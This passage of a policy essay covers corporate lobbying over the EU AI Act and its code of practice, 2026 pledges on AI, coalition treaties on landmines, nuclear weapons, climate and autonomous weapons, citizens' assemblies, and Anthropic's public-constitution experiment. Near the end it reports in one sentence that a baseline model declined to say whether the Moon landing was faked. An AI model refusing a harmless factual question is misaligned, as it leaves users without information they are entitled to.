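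Like the policymaker interviews, these interviews cannot show how common a view is. Nathan and Hyams submitted the paper in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released. Several prominent AI scientists have since called publicly for regulation, so attitudes in the field may have changed considerably.

### Unequal access in Brussels

Capture occurs when those who should be restrained shape the rules in their own favour. It can happen without bribery, because officials who hear mostly from companies may come to see a problem as the companies do. AI companies have the money to meet officials often and to spend on elections.

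Some of the best figures on who meets policymakers concern the European Union's AI Act. Segerie counts 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with industry. The count comes from *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying but worked from published records. Google alone had ten meetings, only two fewer than all civil society groups together. Members of the European Parliament were a little more balanced. Two-thirds of the 277 meetings on AI they registered in 2023 were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in the previous four years.

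The companies also had more detailed material to bring to meetings than a small charity could easily produce. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set each institution's version of the law beside Meta's preferred wording and its reasons. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company had not put on the market.

It is harder to show that the meetings changed the law. In March 2023 the Parliament's lead negotiators proposed classing systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Lobbying meetings peaked that month, and the Parliament later chose lighter rules. Corporate Europe Observatory considers this a success for the lobbyists, but some members of Parliament had their own objections, for example that the proposal would cover many harmless activities. The French government also wanted to protect Mistral, a new French AI company.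 The companies did not get everything they wanted, since the final Act regulates general-purpose models and places extra duties on the most powerful ones.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act states these duties in broad terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Drafting began in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the text, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and government could comment on it.

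Access was unequal here too. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants sent written comments or voted online for the questions they wanted answered. Some separate meetings may be justified, because only the developers know whether a proposed test is practical. But a workshop of developers includes nobody with a reason to challenge what they all say, whereas the ozone panels brought together companies with opposed interests. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* adds that companies had already weakened the Act itself during a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023.

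The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July, about ten weeks late. The most disputed change concerned the risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of risks to consider, and civil society groups objected. The final code requires developers to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The outcome was fairly good for reducing catastrophic risk, because developers must still assess the worst dangers despite the lobbying.

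OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the initial list of signatories. Signing is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while Meta has to show it in some other way.

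Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office also needs tests for the risks in the code, and Segerie's think tank is helping to develop one for harmful manipulation. But in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, written shortly before the powers took effect, Segerie doubts that fines will follow. Segerie points to the EU's law on social media, which has led to very little strong enforcement, and considers it plausible that even obvious violations of the AI Act will go without a meaningful penalty.

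### Promises made in late 2026

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The companies that had signed the European code had already accepted most of the Call's commitments in a stricter form.

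Three weeks later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, made a more ambitious proposal. They suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would measure the gap by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text.

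Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capability and is easy to game. Using it would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. Limits on CFCs to protect the ozone layer similarly led companies to switch to HFCs, which warm the climate.

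The exchange shows why developers are useful partners, since few outsiders could have identified this weakness within a week. It also shows why they should not settle the question alone, because each company knows how its own models would score and can favour a measure that would restrain its competitors more than itself. Rivals that agree to hold back products may also need a government's approval under competition law.

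### Safeguards against capture

Published records make unequal access visible. Corporate Europe Observatory could count meetings because officials had to register them, but it had to ask the Swedish government for the papers that companies sent during the final negotiations. Kergueno (2025) announced in *New data, more corporate access?* that a public database now includes lobbying meetings held by the Commission's managers as well as its most senior officials.

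But publishing records of meetings has not made access equal. Industry's share of the Parliament's registered meetings on AI rose even though anyone could look them up. Pacheco (2026) reports a similar pattern for the EU's plan to clean up heavy industry. The same campaign group counted more than 750 meetings with lobbyists about that plan in a year. Records are most useful to someone who can act on them, such as a parliamentary committee that refuses to consider a draft until officials have met the other side.

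Reserved seats guarantee that companies are not the only participants. The ozone panels are good evidence for reserving seats, but those seats went to people who had both the knowledge and a motive to challenge the producers. A seat does not enable a charity with two employees to challenge a company that arrives with 134 pages of amendments. Public money for independent experts would help. Organisers also need to count trade associations together with their members, because large companies more than double their access to EU climate policymakers through such networks, according to Transparency International EU.

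The evidence is strongest for binding fallback rules, which take effect if companies do not cooperate. CFC producers researched substitutes when they expected regulation in the 1970s, stopped when it seemed less likely in 1980, and resumed when it seemed likely again in 1986. Parson found a similar pattern on the panels, where companies that thought they could block further controls sent weaker experts and produced weaker reports. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a company could not escape the rules by moving to one of them.

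Under the AI Act, the Commission could have written common rules itself if the code had not been ready by August 2025 or had been inadequate, so companies had less to gain from delay. The Paris Call and the DNA consortium have no similar fallback. The consortium's members pay for screening and can lose customers to companies that don't. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove that disadvantage, so the members have a commercial reason to support it, much as DuPont did once it had decided to leave the CFC business.

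## Coalitions formed without the most powerful states

A government can require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, but nobody can force a nuclear-armed state to disarm. When the states that control a hazard refuse to negotiate, other states can still agree on a rule among themselves and hope it eventually influences those that stayed away.

The ban on landmines is the usual model for such coalitions. In 1996, arms talks that required consensus produced only modest limits, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate separately. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a complete ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined, although the United States hardly used landmines for decades afterwards. A ban on cluster bombs followed in 2008. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016, saying that the political climate made export approvals hard to get.

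Such a treaty can affect states that don't join it. Members may have to stop helping allies with the banned weapon, banks may refuse to finance its makers, and officials may find the weapon harder to defend as normal. These effects can weaken when members leave. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all worried about Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

### How the nuclear ban treaty came about

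Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), five states that already had nuclear weapons promised to pursue disarmament, and the other members promised not to acquire any. By 2010, many of the members without nuclear weapons had lost patience. In April 2010, Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, urged diplomats to discuss what the weapons do to people as well as their military uses. The following month, the NPT's members expressed concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any nuclear attack.

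Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. About 127 governments came to Oslo in March 2013, where the chair concluded that no state or international body could adequately help the victims of a nuclear explosion. At Nayarit in February 2014, the Mexican chair called for a legally binding agreement. Attendance rose to 158 states at the Vienna conference that December, where Austria pledged to help fill the "legal gap" on nuclear weapons. 127 states eventually endorsed the pledge.

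The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT boycotted the first two meetings, though the United States and Britain attended the third, in Vienna. The boycott probably made it easier to shift the debate from deterrence, where the experts are mostly military planners from nuclear-armed states, to burns, radiation and failed harvests, where the experts are doctors, climate scientists and survivors. The Red Cross could speak from experience because it had sent help to Hiroshima in 1945.

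The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which doctors in Australia helped start in 2007, brought together hundreds of groups and coordinated their work at the conferences. It pressed governments to negotiate a ban even if no nuclear-armed state took part. Earlier disarmament plans had generally needed the cooperation of nuclear-armed states.

The choice of forum mattered as much as the argument, because the UN General Assembly decides by vote and the nuclear-armed states could not veto the plan. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to begin negotiations, although the United States had urged its NATO allies to vote no. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations, because its parliament insisted after a public petition. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, while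 the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

The treaty entered into force in January 2021, 90 days after the fiftieth ratification. It prohibits members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from hosting another country's. It also requires them to help people under their jurisdiction who have been harmed by nuclear use or testing. A nuclear-armed state may join before it disarms if it agrees to a plan with deadlines.

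### Two review conferences in 2026

The nuclear weapons ban treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they are a majority of the world's countries. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan among the other absentees.

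The parties ended the conference with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (quoted in Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). Helping victims is worthwhile and can be done without a nuclear-armed state's permission, but it takes money, and many of the richest countries are outside the treaty.

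The NPT's members had done worse in May, when four weeks of talks ended without agreement on an eight-page document. It was the third review conference in a row to end that way. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) explains that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, saw there was no consensus and never put the document forward for adoption.

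The ban treaty's members can agree more easily because they already reject nuclear weapons. Most also belonged to the NPT and to regional nuclear-weapon-free zones before they joined, so the ban did not require them to give up any warheads. More than 12,000 warheads remain in the world, and the treaty can affect them only through pressure on states outside it.

### Banks, voters and allies

In a 2021 report, ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX counted 338 financial institutions with significant investments in companies that help make nuclear weapons. In a report published in early 2025, they counted 260. The large Dutch pension fund ABP announced in January 2018 that it would sell such investments, citing changes in society, including at the international level. The timing is consistent with an effect of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but Norway's government pension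 fund had excluded nuclear weapons makers more than a decade earlier.

Although the number of investors fell, the remaining institutions held about $514 billion in shares and bonds in the 2025 report, up from $477 billion a year earlier, partly because share prices rose. When one investor sells a share, someone else has to buy it. If losing some of its lenders forced a weapons maker to pay an extra 0.1 percentage points on a $1 billion loan, it would pay $1 million more a year, which it could probably pass on to a defence ministry. Cluster bomb makers depended more on export customers, so political pressure could reduce their sales.

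Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog surveyed people in Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, and found that about 75% wanted the country to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and 18% were opposed. They showed randomly chosen participants Japanese government arguments against joining, or told them that other people disapproved of the treaty. Neither turned the majority against it.

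But many people would support joining only under certain conditions. Michal Onderco and colleagues found that the Dutch public largely wanted to join alongside NATO allies or nuclear-armed states. A poll question that doesn't mention allies could therefore overstate support for joining alone. Fear of war also changes opinions. In a German poll in June 2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, about half of respondents wanted American nuclear weapons to stay in the country, far more than in a similar poll a year earlier.

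Allied governments have moved away from the treaty since then. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands observed the first meeting of its parties in 2022, but the Netherlands skipped the second in 2023, and no NATO member attended the third in March 2025. That June, Britain announced it would buy aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs. According to the campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026), some Japanese politicians want to relax their country's long-standing policy against letting nuclear weapons in. Australia's governing Labor Party promised in 2018 to sign the treaty, but after more than four years in office it has only sent observers, including the deputy speaker of Australia's lower house in 2026.

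Supporters of the treaty can cite one statement that nuclear-armed rivals endorsed. In June 2022 the treaty's parties condemned all nuclear threats, and in November the G20 countries, including Russia, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". ICAN credits the treaty with helping to spread this language. It may have helped, but China had its own reasons to discourage Russian threats, and Xi Jinping had spoken against them earlier that month.

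### The case against the ban

NATO governments said in 2020 that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would not eliminate a single nuclear weapon and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Critics worry that states will put their effort into the forum they prefer and take the NPT less seriously. They also object that the ban does not require members to accept the strictest inspections of their civilian nuclear programmes.

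Supporters reply that the treaty carries out the NPT's promise of disarmament, that members must keep any inspections they already accept, and that the nuclear-armed states caused the division by keeping their weapons. The record of NPT conferences mostly supports them. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, two years before the ban treaty existed. In 2022 Russia objected to wording about the Ukrainian nuclear power station it occupied, and in 2026 the main obstacle was Iran. Resentment over the ban may have made compromise harder, but it did not cause any of the three breakdowns.

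The other complaint is that the strategy puts pressure only on democracies. A Dutch campaigner can petition parliament or embarrass a pension fund, whereas a Russian or Chinese campaigner who tried this would risk prison. If the ban persuaded European countries to return the roughly 100 American nuclear bombs on their territory but had no effect on Russia, it might weaken deterrence.

Supporters answer that authoritarian governments also care what other countries think of them. Kazakhstan, a military ally of Russia and the site of hundreds of Soviet nuclear tests, has joined the treaty, so its members are not all friends of the West. But the critics are largely right about where the pressure falls. So far that pressure has been too weak to do much of what they fear, which also limits what supporters can achieve through the treaty.

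### How small islands won the 1.5-degree goal

Small island states also had little power over climate change, but they negotiated with the large emitters instead of writing a treaty without them.

The Alliance of Small Island States, founded in 1990, argued that 2 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels would leave some of its members uninhabitable. At the 2009 Copenhagen summit, its members campaigned under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". Governments did not adopt a 1.5 °C limit, but they agreed to review whether 2 °C was strict enough. Scientists and negotiators met for the review between 2013 and 2015. According to the review's report, 2 °C was not a safe limit. The alliance could then cite an official process that its opponents had accepted.

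In 2015 Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, quietly assembled what became the High Ambition Coalition. It linked vulnerable countries with the European Union, and the United States joined during the Paris conference that December. This made it harder for China, India and the oil exporters to present the dispute as one between rich and poor countries.

The Paris Agreement commits governments to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. To secure this commitment, small island states accepted an American demand that governments state that the agreement's article on climate damage provided no basis for liability or compensation.

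The 1.5 °C goal had effects that the islands could not have achieved alone. Governments asked the UN's climate science panel to study warming of 1.5 °C, and its 2018 report found that meeting the goal would require net zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050. Many governments and companies then adopted that date. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that 1.5 °C was the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal and that states had legal duties to act on climate change. A group of Pacific law students had started the campaign for this opinion, and Vanuatu had led it.

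Emissions have changed much less than the targets have. Each government sets its own pledge. The global average temperature in 2024 was about 1.55 °C above pre-industrial levels. In 2025, the UN Environment Programme projected that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming this century, down from the 3 to 3.5 °C projected before the Paris Agreement. Much of the improvement is due to cheaper solar power and batteries. The United States left the agreement for a second time in January 2026.

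Even so, the islands probably achieved more than the nuclear ban coalition has. The large emitters signed up to the goal, so campaigners and courts can hold them to it. The islands also had advantages that opponents of nuclear weapons lack. A government can accept a temperature goal without giving anything up that year, and cutting emissions can save money, whereas a nuclear-armed state that joins the ban has to agree to give up its arsenal.

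### A call for red lines on AI

In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed it, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and some staff of leading AI companies. Segerie's think tank, CeSIA, organised it with The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to enforce the agreement.

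The call did not say what the lines should be, unlike the list that scientists had drawn up in Beijing the year before. This made it easier to sign but postponed the hardest negotiation. Its organisers suggested examples, including a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. The United States and China had already accepted human control of that decision in 2024, so this ban would have added little to what the two countries had agreed.

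Two days after the announcement, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on binding red lines. Some of them had signed the Paris Call with AI companies in November, but it contains no common limits.

A coalition of other countries could have more influence over AI than the ban treaty's members have over nuclear weapons. American developers want to sell in Europe, India and Brazil, and their chip suppliers depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. A country can require outside testing before a model is sold there, whereas Austria, a member of the ban treaty, has nothing that Russia needs for its missiles. Such a requirement would work less well for a model used only inside the company that built it, or one that anyone can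 download. The coalition would also have to withstand American tariff threats.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, show the problem with including every powerful state in negotiations. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Slow progress in the same forum led Canada to start separate talks on landmines.

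At the November 2026 review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to start negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same states as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment.

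The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover AI weapons and that any talks must take account of states' defence interests. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia also blocked the conference's agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate". *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (CNA, 2026) names Israel as another opponent.

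On 21 November, the members agreed that a group of experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP that the experts should work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states could regulate instead (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Thöni considered the agreement a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down".

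The campaigners have the better case, because either Russia or the United States can block a binding text again in 2028. If that happened, the states that want a treaty could still take the experts' draft elsewhere, most obviously to the General Assembly. In December 2024 the Assembly voted by 166 to 3 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Far fewer states might vote for a ban than for consultations.

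Whether they should leave depends mostly on how much a strict treaty would affect outsiders. Suppose its members owned 5% of the world's autonomous weapons and the treaty halved the danger from those weapons. The total danger would fall by 2.5%, so a weak rule that everyone accepted would do more good if it reduced the total by 4%. But the strict treaty would do more good than the weak rule if it also reduced the danger from outsiders' weapons by more than about 1.6% (0.025 + 0.95 × 0.016 ≈ 0.04).

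That condition is easy to meet, and the landmine ban probably met it by a wide margin. But the major powers could manage without most of their landmines, while the war in Ukraine has convinced many armies that they need more autonomous drones. Members of the nuclear ban treaty own no nuclear weapons, so the first term is zero and the result depends entirely on s. A coalition on autonomous weapons would start in a better position if it included some countries that make them.

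## Asking members of the public to deliberate

The Netherlands took part in the negotiations on the nuclear ban because of a public petition. A petition shows that many people want something, but not whether they would still want it after hearing the case against it. A citizens' assembly is a way to find out. Organisers use a lottery to choose a group that reflects the population, and its members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Cremer and Kemp, who think the field of existential risk is unrepresentative, want the field's policy proposals to go through such assemblies.

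### How a citizens' assembly works

Organisers usually start by inviting thousands of randomly chosen people. They then hold a second lottery among those who accept, weighted so that the members match the population in age, sex, education and region. The weighting matters because assemblies are small. A random group of 40 would have about a 13% chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 5% of the population (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13).

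Most people decline the invitation, and those who accept may care more about the subject than those who don't. Britain's climate assembly therefore also matched its members to the public on how worried they were about climate change. Members may also drop out later. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for choosing the reserves who would best keep the group representative.

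The members then hear from experts and campaigners who disagree with each other, and can question them. They discuss the evidence at small tables with a trained moderator. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) reviews research on group judgement and reports that groups do better when everyone speaks for roughly the same time, and that this matters more than how clever the individual members are. Most of that research was not about assemblies, but it suggests that moderators may improve a group's judgement by balancing speaking time.

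Finally, the members draft recommendations and vote on them. How the government responds depends on what it promised. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, which set up a permanent system in 2019, the parliament must debate the recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects. Many other governments have no such duty, so most assemblies consult the public without sharing power with it.

An opinion poll measures what people think now, including people who have never thought about the question. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) writes that polls on AI regulation only broadly indicate how people might judge a particular proposal. An assembly shows what a cross-section of the public would recommend after learning more, and why. It is worse than a large poll at measuring how common a view is, because a random group of 100 that splits evenly has a margin of error of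 about ten percentage points.

After hearing several weekends of evidence, the members also no longer think like the rest of the public, who may reject their recommendations. In Ireland, 64% of an assembly's members favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, and 66% of voters then chose to repeal the constitutional ban in 2018. But in 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that came from another assembly's work. The government had changed the assembly's wording, so it is hard to know whether voters disliked the assembly's proposals or the government's changes.

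### Three climate assemblies

| | Ireland | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 99 and a chair | 150 | 108 |
| Meetings | Two weekends in 2017 | Seven long weekends, October 2019 to June 2020 | Six weekends, January to May 2020 |
| Question | How to make Ireland a leader in tackling climate change | How to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, fairly | How to reach net zero emissions by 2050 |
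| Recommendations | 13 | 149 | More than 50 |
| Who asked | Parliament | President and government | Six committees of the House of Commons |
| Became law | At least three, in some form | Between a tenth and two-thirds, depending on the count | None as a direct result |

The Irish assembly spent much less time on climate change than the other two, but probably had the clearest effect. A parliamentary committee reviewed its recommendations, and the government then drew up a climate plan. Ireland passed a law to raise its carbon tax every year until 2030 and gave its climate advisers the job of proposing carbon budgets. It also let households sell solar power to the grid, though European rules already required something similar. The government did not adopt a tax on farm emissions, which 89% of members had supported. This was one of the most important recommendations because farming produces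 more than a third of Ireland's emissions.

President Emmanuel Macron created the French convention after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over fuel taxes. He promised to put its proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or directly into regulations. When it reported, he rejected three of its 149 proposals, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends. Parliament passed a climate law in August 2021.

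The French government said it was carrying out more than 100 of the proposals, at least in part. In the spring of 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre counted about 10% that had survived unchanged. Both counts can be right, because many proposals became law in a weaker form, which the government could count as carried out in part. For example, the convention proposed ending domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only a few routes. The convention also proposed a tax on cars heavier than 1,400 kg, but the government set the threshold at 1,800 kg.

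The counts also depend on whether they include promises, measures already planned, and proposals that only the European Union could carry out. None of the counts reflects the effect on emissions, because a compulsory renovation programme and a new product label each count as one proposal. The members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10, and 2.5 for whether it would get France close to the 40% cut.

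British ministers had made no promise, because parliamentary committees had commissioned the assembly. In November 2020, two months after it reported, the government announced that sales of new petrol and diesel cars would end in 2030. The assembly had recommended a date between 2030 and 2035, but ministers had been consulting on bringing the date forward since February. They did not adopt the assembly's proposal for a tax that rises with how often and how far people fly.

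### Participation across hundreds of cases

Three assemblies are too few to show whether participation generally leads to better decisions. Some researchers have instead collected published case studies of many kinds of participation and scored each one on the same questions.

In a 2002 study, Thomas Beierle, then at the think tank Resources for the Future, examined 239 cases of participation in American environmental decisions. In most cases with enough information to judge, participants had improved the decision or contributed new facts, ideas or analysis. More intensive processes, such as negotiations that aimed at consensus, scored better than public hearings. But many participants in the intensive processes represented organised interests, so the result is weaker evidence about assemblies of ordinary citizens.

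In a 2023 study of 305 environmental decisions in 22 Western democracies, Jens Newig, Nicolas Jager and colleagues found that decisions with more participation tended to set stronger environmental standards. Giving participants real power over the decision was the most consistent predictor of stronger standards, though such standards do not guarantee results such as cleaner water. In an earlier analysis of 47 cases, Newig and Oliver Fritsch found that the results depended heavily on what the participants wanted. If most participants oppose a restriction, giving them more power is unlikely to strengthen it.

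Officials may also invite participation more often when a dispute is easy to resolve. Suppose that 100 disputes are easy and 100 are hard, and that 70% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones end well whether or not the public takes part. If officials invite participation in 80 of the easy disputes and 20 of the hard ones, 62% of the disputes with participation will end well, compared with 38% of the others. Participation would appear to raise the success rate by 24 percentage points even though it had no effect.

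Newig and colleagues adjusted for differences between cases, but only those that the case studies recorded. The bias can also make participation look less effective than it is, because some agencies turn to the public only when they are stuck. Researchers may prefer to write about successes, which would have the opposite effect. The two large studies are decent evidence that participation does not usually make environmental decisions worse, but weaker evidence that it improves them.

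### What NASA asked about asteroids

In 2014, NASA tried something like an assembly on a catastrophic risk. ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and think tanks, held day-long forums for NASA in Phoenix and Boston with a total of 186 people. The organisers chose participants from those who applied, aiming to match each state's population and limit the number of space enthusiasts. This method was less representative than a lottery. *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) reports that people who had not finished high school were 14.6% of Arizona's population but only 1% of the applicants in Phoenix.

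The participants watched short films and talked at tables of six to eight, with NASA experts there to answer questions. When asked how to look for dangerous asteroids, 88% preferred space telescopes to the existing system or a larger network on the ground. The group also considered how to respond to ten threats, including a "planet-killing" asteroid with a one in ten chance of striking two decades later. Overall, they chose a nuclear explosion most often, but many accepted it only when a vast impact was likely, and a few rejected it even then.

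NASA also had to choose between two technical options for its planned Asteroid Redirect Mission, which would bring material from an asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to study. Option A was to capture a whole asteroid about ten metres across, and Option B was to pick up a boulder from a much larger one. Option B won 76% of the votes, with 91% in Boston and 62% in Phoenix. Its supporters thought, among other things, that it would teach NASA more about defending the planet.

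The organisers sent these results to NASA on 1 December 2014, and NASA's analysts briefed the mission's managers on them nine days later. In March 2015 NASA chose Option B. *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (Farooque and Kessler, 2023) gathers the recollections of people involved. Kessler, who had worked on the project at NASA, understood that the forums were not among the formal criteria for the decision, although NASA's leaders asked for a summary. Lindley Johnson, the agency's planetary defence officer, had expected the public to choose Option B and thought their support may have "pushed it over the threshold". So the forums probably helped an option that was already doing well.

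Cowing (2015), in *NASA Pays For Decision Making Advice On A Decision It Already Made*, complained that the participants had seen only NASA's material, although Congress and many planetary scientists doubted that the mission was worthwhile. Cowing later added that some results had reached NASA before it chose, which weakens the complaint in the title. The complaint about the material is harder to answer, because NASA's team had wanted the forums to discuss how to capture an asteroid rather than why. Participants mostly agreed afterwards that the information was unbiased, but people who have not heard the critics can't easily tell what is missing. The government cancelled the mission in 2017, an option participants had never been asked about.

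The forums may have mattered more for planetary defence itself. In 2014, many people at NASA thought the agency should only support astronomers, but participants wanted it to take a leading role and did not trust private companies with the job. NASA opened an office to coordinate planetary defence in January 2016. However, it already had a strong reason to reorganise, because its inspector general had criticised its work on asteroids in September 2014.

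The organisers had quoted less than $200,000 for a pilot, a tiny fraction of the mission's cost, but NASA held no more forums. Kessler attributes the earlier forums to an unusual combination of a budget, support from senior managers and someone whose job was to try such things. Farooque says other federal agencies have since paid for larger forums but have not used them to make decisions.

### A constitution for a chatbot

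Anthropic has let members of the public influence a technical product more directly. It trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to prefer answers that follow a written list of principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to see what would happen if the public wrote the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

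The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants went to a website where they could vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave and, after voting on enough of them, add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and anything the training could not deliver. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

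The researchers then used the pattern of votes to divide participants into two groups with different opinions, and scored each statement s by multiplying the share of each group g that agreed with it:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s)

GAC stands for group-aware consensus. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, while one with 99% and 50% scores about 0.50. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cutoff at 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the result as a kind of majority rule. This is partly fair, since the formula does not protect a minority scattered across both groups, but it does stop the larger group from outvoting the smaller one.

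About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Raters found Anthropic's model slightly more harmless. Its Elo score was 22 points higher, which implies that it would win about 53% of direct comparisons, and the difference was barely statistically significant. When the researchers asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, and Anthropic's declined to answer.

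So public input can change a model without making it less capable. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the public's wishes, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model obeys each individual principle. In 2024, Anthropic used one result in its Claude 3 models, adding a principle about people with disabilities to their constitution.

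The experiment was closer to a poll than an assembly, since participants did not hear evidence or talk to one another. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. They asked participants how a chatbot should behave, which is largely a separate question from whether a company should build a more dangerous one.

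### Public assemblies on AI

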